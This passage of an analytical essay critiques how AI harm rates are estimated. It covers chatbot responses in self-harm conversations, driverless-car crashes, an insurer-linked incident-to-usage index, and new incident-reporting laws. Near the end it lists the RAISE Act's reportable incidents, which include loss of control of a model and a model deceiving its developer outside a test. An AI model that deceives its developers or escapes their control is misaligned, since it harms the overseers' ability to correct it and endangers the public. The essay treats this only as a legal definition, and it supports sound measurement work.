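To estimate harm, they multiplied the number of conversations by the share of poor responses. They assumed this share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave an estimated 2.4 million poor responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of poor responses fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, so they again classified the trend as mitigating.

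The entire fall comes from two assumed improvements, in August and October 2025, based on OpenAI's tests of its own models. In one test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the August version of GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer 77% of the time and the October version 91%. OpenAI chose the test cases because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The true share of poor responses in 2024 was therefore probably well below 60%, and the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high.

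The trend could still be right if ordinary conversations improved in the same proportion as the difficult ones. The October step offers some support for this. The drop from 20% to 8% is a 60% reduction, and OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real use. But gains were smaller on other tests. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), failures on requests for self-harm instructions fell 44% between the same two versions, from 19.5% to 11%.

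There is less evidence for the earlier step, from 60% to 20%. Clinicians who compared answers for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesired ones from the October model than from the older GPT-4o. Mengesha and colleagues' figures imply that poor responses fell by 87% over the whole period. If they instead fell by 52% in October and not at all before then, the rate for 2025 would be only about a fifth lower than for 2024, and total harm would have grown about 2.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

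Applying these results to every chatbot is even harder to justify. OpenAI's updates did not change Google's Gemini or Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. ChatGPT's share of web traffic was also falling, from about 75% to 60% in the figures Mengesha and colleagues used. They point out that character services are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases, and that these services tend to agree with their users. The estimate could therefore show an improvement even if there was none for the people at greatest risk.

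Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. They used uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. Before the final adjustment, about 82% of draws would show a falling rate, so the 58.6% is not the probability that the rate fell. The simulation varies harm and exposure independently, even though the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of poor responses. An error in the number of users therefore cancels out when harm is divided by exposure. The accuracy of the rate depends on the estimated shares of 60%, 20% and 8%, which the simulation doesn't test directly.

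### When the data do not support a rate

Mengesha and colleagues also used yearly reports from the telecoms company Verizon to try to find out how often AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies lead to data breaches. Recorded breaches at financial companies with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the company was unknown for most of the sector's breaches, so the fall among large companies may reflect only which cases reached Verizon.

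None of the sources recorded whether the attackers had used AI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now involve it, so the question became one about cyberattacks in general. The denominator is even harder to measure, because it should include every attempted attack, and attackers don't announce their attempts and companies rarely report the ones that fail. The number of large financial companies, perhaps 1,500 to 2,500 worldwide, can't be used instead, because each company may face many more attacks than before.

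For wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error, some information about exposure was available, but too little about harm. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. AIID had six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, but the estimated number of people affected rose from six to between 15 and 71. These figures include only arrests that reached the courts or the press. They are also not enough to compare 2024 with 2025, as Mengesha and colleagues had set out to do.

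The exposure should be the number of arrests that followed a facial recognition lead, but nobody publishes that number. Mengesha and colleagues instead used the share of US cities whose police have the technology. They extrapolated from 20% in a 2020 sample to 27% in 2024 and 32% in 2025 (range 25% to 56%). But this share doesn't change when police who already have the software search more often, and police searches using one company's software doubled in about a year.

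For investment scams that use deepfakes, by contrast, nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, so harm probably increased, but Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether attempts or losses grew faster.

### A falling rate with a growing total

In both worked cases, the estimated rate fell while the estimated harm grew. Driverless cars had 42% fewer reported crashes per mile in 2025 than in 2024, but they drove 3.3 times as far, so reported crashes rose 1.9-fold. Chatbots gave poor responses 44% less often, but they had three times as many conversations, so the total rose 1.7-fold. When exposure triples, the rate has to fall by more than two-thirds for total harm to fall.

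The label "mitigating" is therefore easy to misread. It means each use became less harmful, and Mengesha and colleagues stress that total harm can still be large and growing. The rate is more useful for someone deciding whether to get into a driverless car, but a crisis service needs the total to plan for the number of people who need help.

Yearly totals can also hide a change of direction within a year, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Their chatbot assumptions imply about 31,000 poor responses a week in January 2024, with 34 million users and 60% of the relevant responses poor. For December 2025, with 243 million users and 8% poor responses, they imply about 29,000. If the assumptions are right, weekly harm had returned to about its January 2024 level by the end of 2025, even though the total for 2025 was two-thirds higher than for 2024.

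## Comparing all incidents with all AI use

People who cite a rising total usually want to know about AI as a whole. Rates for driverless cars or chatbots are too narrow for that, so they would need one rate that covers all incidents and all use. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate such a rate, similar to road deaths per vehicle mile, for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT). They found that usage had grown about five times as much as incidents.

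The calculation comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. It therefore has a commercial interest in persuading people that agents are reliable enough to insure and risky enough to need insurance, and the report argues for both. The report's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, insurers and universities, but it notes that they don't necessarily endorse every claim.

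### How the ratio works

The incident index combines four series:

- AIID entries that involve generative or frontier AI;
- OpenAI's disclosures, which average the notices it received under the EU's Digital Services Act, the moderation measures it took on its own initiative, and the content it reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children;
- Anthropic's disclosures, which average the accounts it banned and the content it reported to the same center;
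- lawsuits about generative or frontier AI, 173 of them filed from 2023 to 2025.

The usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the tokens (word fragments) that models process, and business spending on access to frontier models. Trout and colleagues gave business spending double weight because the other four series mostly reflect consumers.

They divided each series by its own 2023 value, so that it starts at 1, and then averaged the series in each index. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26. Dividing the incident index by the usage index gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

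To test the result, they recalculated it without one or two of the series. With one series removed, the ratio for 2025 ranged from 0.112 (leaving out ChatGPT users) to 0.309 (leaving out AIID entries). With two removed, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left out both AIID and the lawsuits, so the incident index was based only on company disclosures. The index then reached 145.8, and the ratio rose steeply.

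Trout and colleagues attribute this reversal partly to missing data. OpenAI's figures under the Digital Services Act begin in 2024. Anthropic has no 2023 figure for banned accounts and reported no content to the center that year, so its later figures can't be expressed as multiples of 2023 levels.

The gaps may also affect the main result, because the published numbers don't fit the description of the indices as simple averages. Four series that average 3.77 add up to 15.08, so after one is removed, the other three can't average more than 5.03, but the reported value without AIID is 5.94. By the same arithmetic, removing ChatGPT's users could raise the usage index to about 24 at most, but the reported value is 33.58. Trout and colleagues may have made an adjustment for the missing years that they don't describe.

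Usage still grew faster than recorded incidents. From 2023 to 2025, AIID's frontier AI entries grew about 2.2-fold and lawsuits about threefold, while business spending grew 25-fold. The checks also show that the fall doesn't depend on any single source, but they can't detect a bias that several sources share. For example, journalists and lawyers may both pursue a smaller fraction of cases as AI failures become familiar.

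### Which measure of usage?

Trout and colleagues also compared some of the series in pairs, and the results differed widely. One comparison covers only a year, so the last column converts each result to an average yearly change.

| Ratio | Period | Final value (start = 100%) | Average value after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index ÷ usage index | 2023–2025 | 19.6% | 44% |
| AIID entries ÷ business spending | 2023–2025 | 8.7% | 29% |
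| Lawsuits ÷ business spending | 2023–2025 | 12.1% | 35% |
| OpenAI moderation actions and reports ÷ ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Only the last row compares a company's incidents with the use of its own product, and it shows by far the smallest fall. OpenAI's actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages grew 5.8-fold. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide a larger improvement. For instance, if the share of violations it found had risen by half, violations per message would have fallen to 58% of their earlier level.

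The rows differ in both what they count as an incident and how they measure usage. Keeping AIID's 2.2-fold growth and changing only the usage measure shows the effect of the denominator alone. Dividing by growth in business spending puts the incident rate at 8.7% of its starting level, and dividing by growth in the full usage index puts it at 11%. ChatGPT's weekly users grew roughly sixfold, from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. Dividing by that growth gives 36%.

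Business spending and token counts are both flawed measures of opportunities for harm. Business spending is a poor match for the incidents because most of them happen to consumers. It also misses some growth in use because prices have fallen. Token counts can overstate growth in use. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a slightly better answer. Google also adds to the count by running AI on every search, whether or not the user wants it.

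User and message counts miss much of what agents do. Someone who runs agents all day counts as one user, as does someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. A single message can start hours of work in which an agent edits files, sends emails or spends money. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. If so, a message sent in 2025 exposed people to more possible errors than one sent in 2023, and counting incidents per message would make agents look more dangerous than counting them per action.

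A single ratio can also fall because the mix of uses changes. Suppose chatbot conversations cause 10 incidents per million uses and coding tasks cause one. With a million uses of each, there are 11 incidents, or 5.5 per million uses. If conversations then grow to 3 million and coding tasks to 27 million, there are 57 incidents, or 1.9 per million. The overall rate has fallen by 65%, although neither use has become safer.

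### Has AI become more reliable?

Trout and colleagues present the falling ratio as a sign that the technology is maturing. They add that users may have learned where AI works well, and that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But the ratio would also fall if people recorded a smaller share of incidents.

Dividing recorded incidents by exposure leaves the harm rate multiplied by the recording probability, so

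**0.196 = growth in h × growth in p**

The harm rate fell by 80% if p didn't change, and by 61% if p halved. If p fell about fivefold, for example from 10% to 2%, AI didn't become any safer per use. With the lowest and highest ratios in the one-series checks, this break-even point is a ninefold and a threefold fall, respectively. For OpenAI's moderation figures, a 12.5% fall in the share of violations detected would be enough to reach the break-even point.

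A fivefold fall in two years is less extreme than it sounds, because usage grew 19-fold. If each use had stayed equally dangerous, AIID would have needed about 19 times as many frontier AI entries in 2025 as in 2023 to keep the ratio constant. Journalists would not have written 19 times as many stories about chatbot errors, and a small group of contributors could hardly have submitted them all. So p probably fell, at least for common and less serious harms, but nobody knows whether it fell by half or by four-fifths.

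Trout and colleagues share this suspicion. They think public attention brings more incidents into AIID, but that growing underreporting "heavily dominates" this effect. They argue that their estimate is still cautious because other biases inflate the incident index, making the true decline steeper. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures include misuse that the companies prevented, and OpenAI's probably also include duplicate notices.

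The reply works only if this inflation grew, because a constant bias would not change the trend. Improved detection is a better argument, because it would raise the companies' figures even if violations per use stayed the same. But improved detection affects the company disclosures, while underreporting affects AIID, and there is no evidence on which effect is larger.

A fall in this index would also be hard to interpret. The index counts alleged harms, in the form of AIID entries, together with account bans, which may have prevented harm. Bans depend on how users behave and how strictly Anthropic enforces its rules, so they could increase even if the model never made a mistake. The lawsuits include copyright claims over training data, which don't become more likely each time someone sends a message. A chatbot user's death can be counted twice, as an AIID entry and as a lawsuit. The index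 also has only three yearly values, so the trend consists of two changes, one of them from a year with incomplete data.

Like a raw count, the ratio ignores severity. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates the expected loss from an automated decision by multiplying the probability that the system fails, the probability that the failure causes harm, and the average size of the loss. Incidents per use can reflect only the two probabilities. If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss per incident grew fivefold, the expected loss per use would stay about the same.

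Trout and colleagues believe the worst losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were suing over deaths. These examples don't show that the typical incident has become more severe. The worst outcome among 19 million uses will usually be worse than the worst among one million, even if the risk of each use hasn't changed. But an insurer, or anyone else who has to pay for the worst outcomes, can lose more money even while the ratio of incidents to use falls.

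### Data that would give a better rate

Companies could most simply improve the comparison by publishing usage and incident figures for the same product and period. OpenAI could report how many conversations it checked and how many violations it found, which would show whether a rise in violations came from more checking. For agents, a count of tasks or actions would be more useful than a count of users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the businesses that use agents keep activity logs for investigators. These logs could also supply the counts of tasks or actions.

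Definitions also have to stay the same from year to year. When OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared chats discoverable, it removed the existing links in bulk. These removals made up over 80% of the moderation measures it took on its own initiative in 2024. Trout and colleagues reasonably left them out. Otherwise, one product decision would have made the 2024 figure more than five times as high.

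Trout and colleagues also want insurers to build a shared database of incidents, with standard fields for the type of system, the kind of harm, the cause and the estimated loss. This would add the data on severity that the ratio lacks. Insurers also know about customers who never make a claim, so they could supply a denominator. The database would still miss harms that nobody can sue or claim for. AIUC would also benefit from it.

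Systematic claim histories for AI agents do not exist yet, according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026). Building them would take years. Insurers also tend to keep their data to themselves because it helps them set prices. Large cyber insurers didn't set up a data-sharing partnership until 2021. Trout and colleagues therefore think governments will have to require companies to disclose severe incidents.

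Several laws already require some reporting, or soon will.

| Law | Who must report | Duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | providers and deployers | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | providers | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | frontier developers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | frontier developers | January 2027 |
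| Illinois's SB 315 | frontier developers | January 2027 |

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's dates for high-risk systems. Under the Act, companies report serious incidents to national authorities or the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports.

The three state laws share the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover only "critical safety incidents". In New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, these are:

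- access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- a model's deception of its developer, outside a test, that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A wrongful arrest or a deepfake scam would not normally qualify, so the reports will overlap very little with AIID.

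None of these laws requires companies to report usage alongside their incidents, so readers won't be able to calculate an incident rate from the published figures alone. A New York report must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four items. Both states exempt individual reports from public records requests and plan to publish only anonymised, aggregated information each year. New York's first publication is due in January 2028, and the Illinois text sets January 2029 for its first.

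They will at least know more about p if regulators also check how complete the reports are, as researchers have done in aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. No comparable figure exists for AI incidents.

New reporting duties can make a count rise. If frontier developers had two qualifying incidents in 2026 and two in 2027, New York's official total would go from zero to two only because the law took effect in between. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours once they have a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The shorter deadline may bring in more reports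 of events that later turn out not to qualify. Any of these reports that reach the press could also add entries to AIID and AIM. An analyst who compares 2027 with 2028 will have to adjust for new reporting duties again, because the EU's duties for high-risk systems begin during that period.
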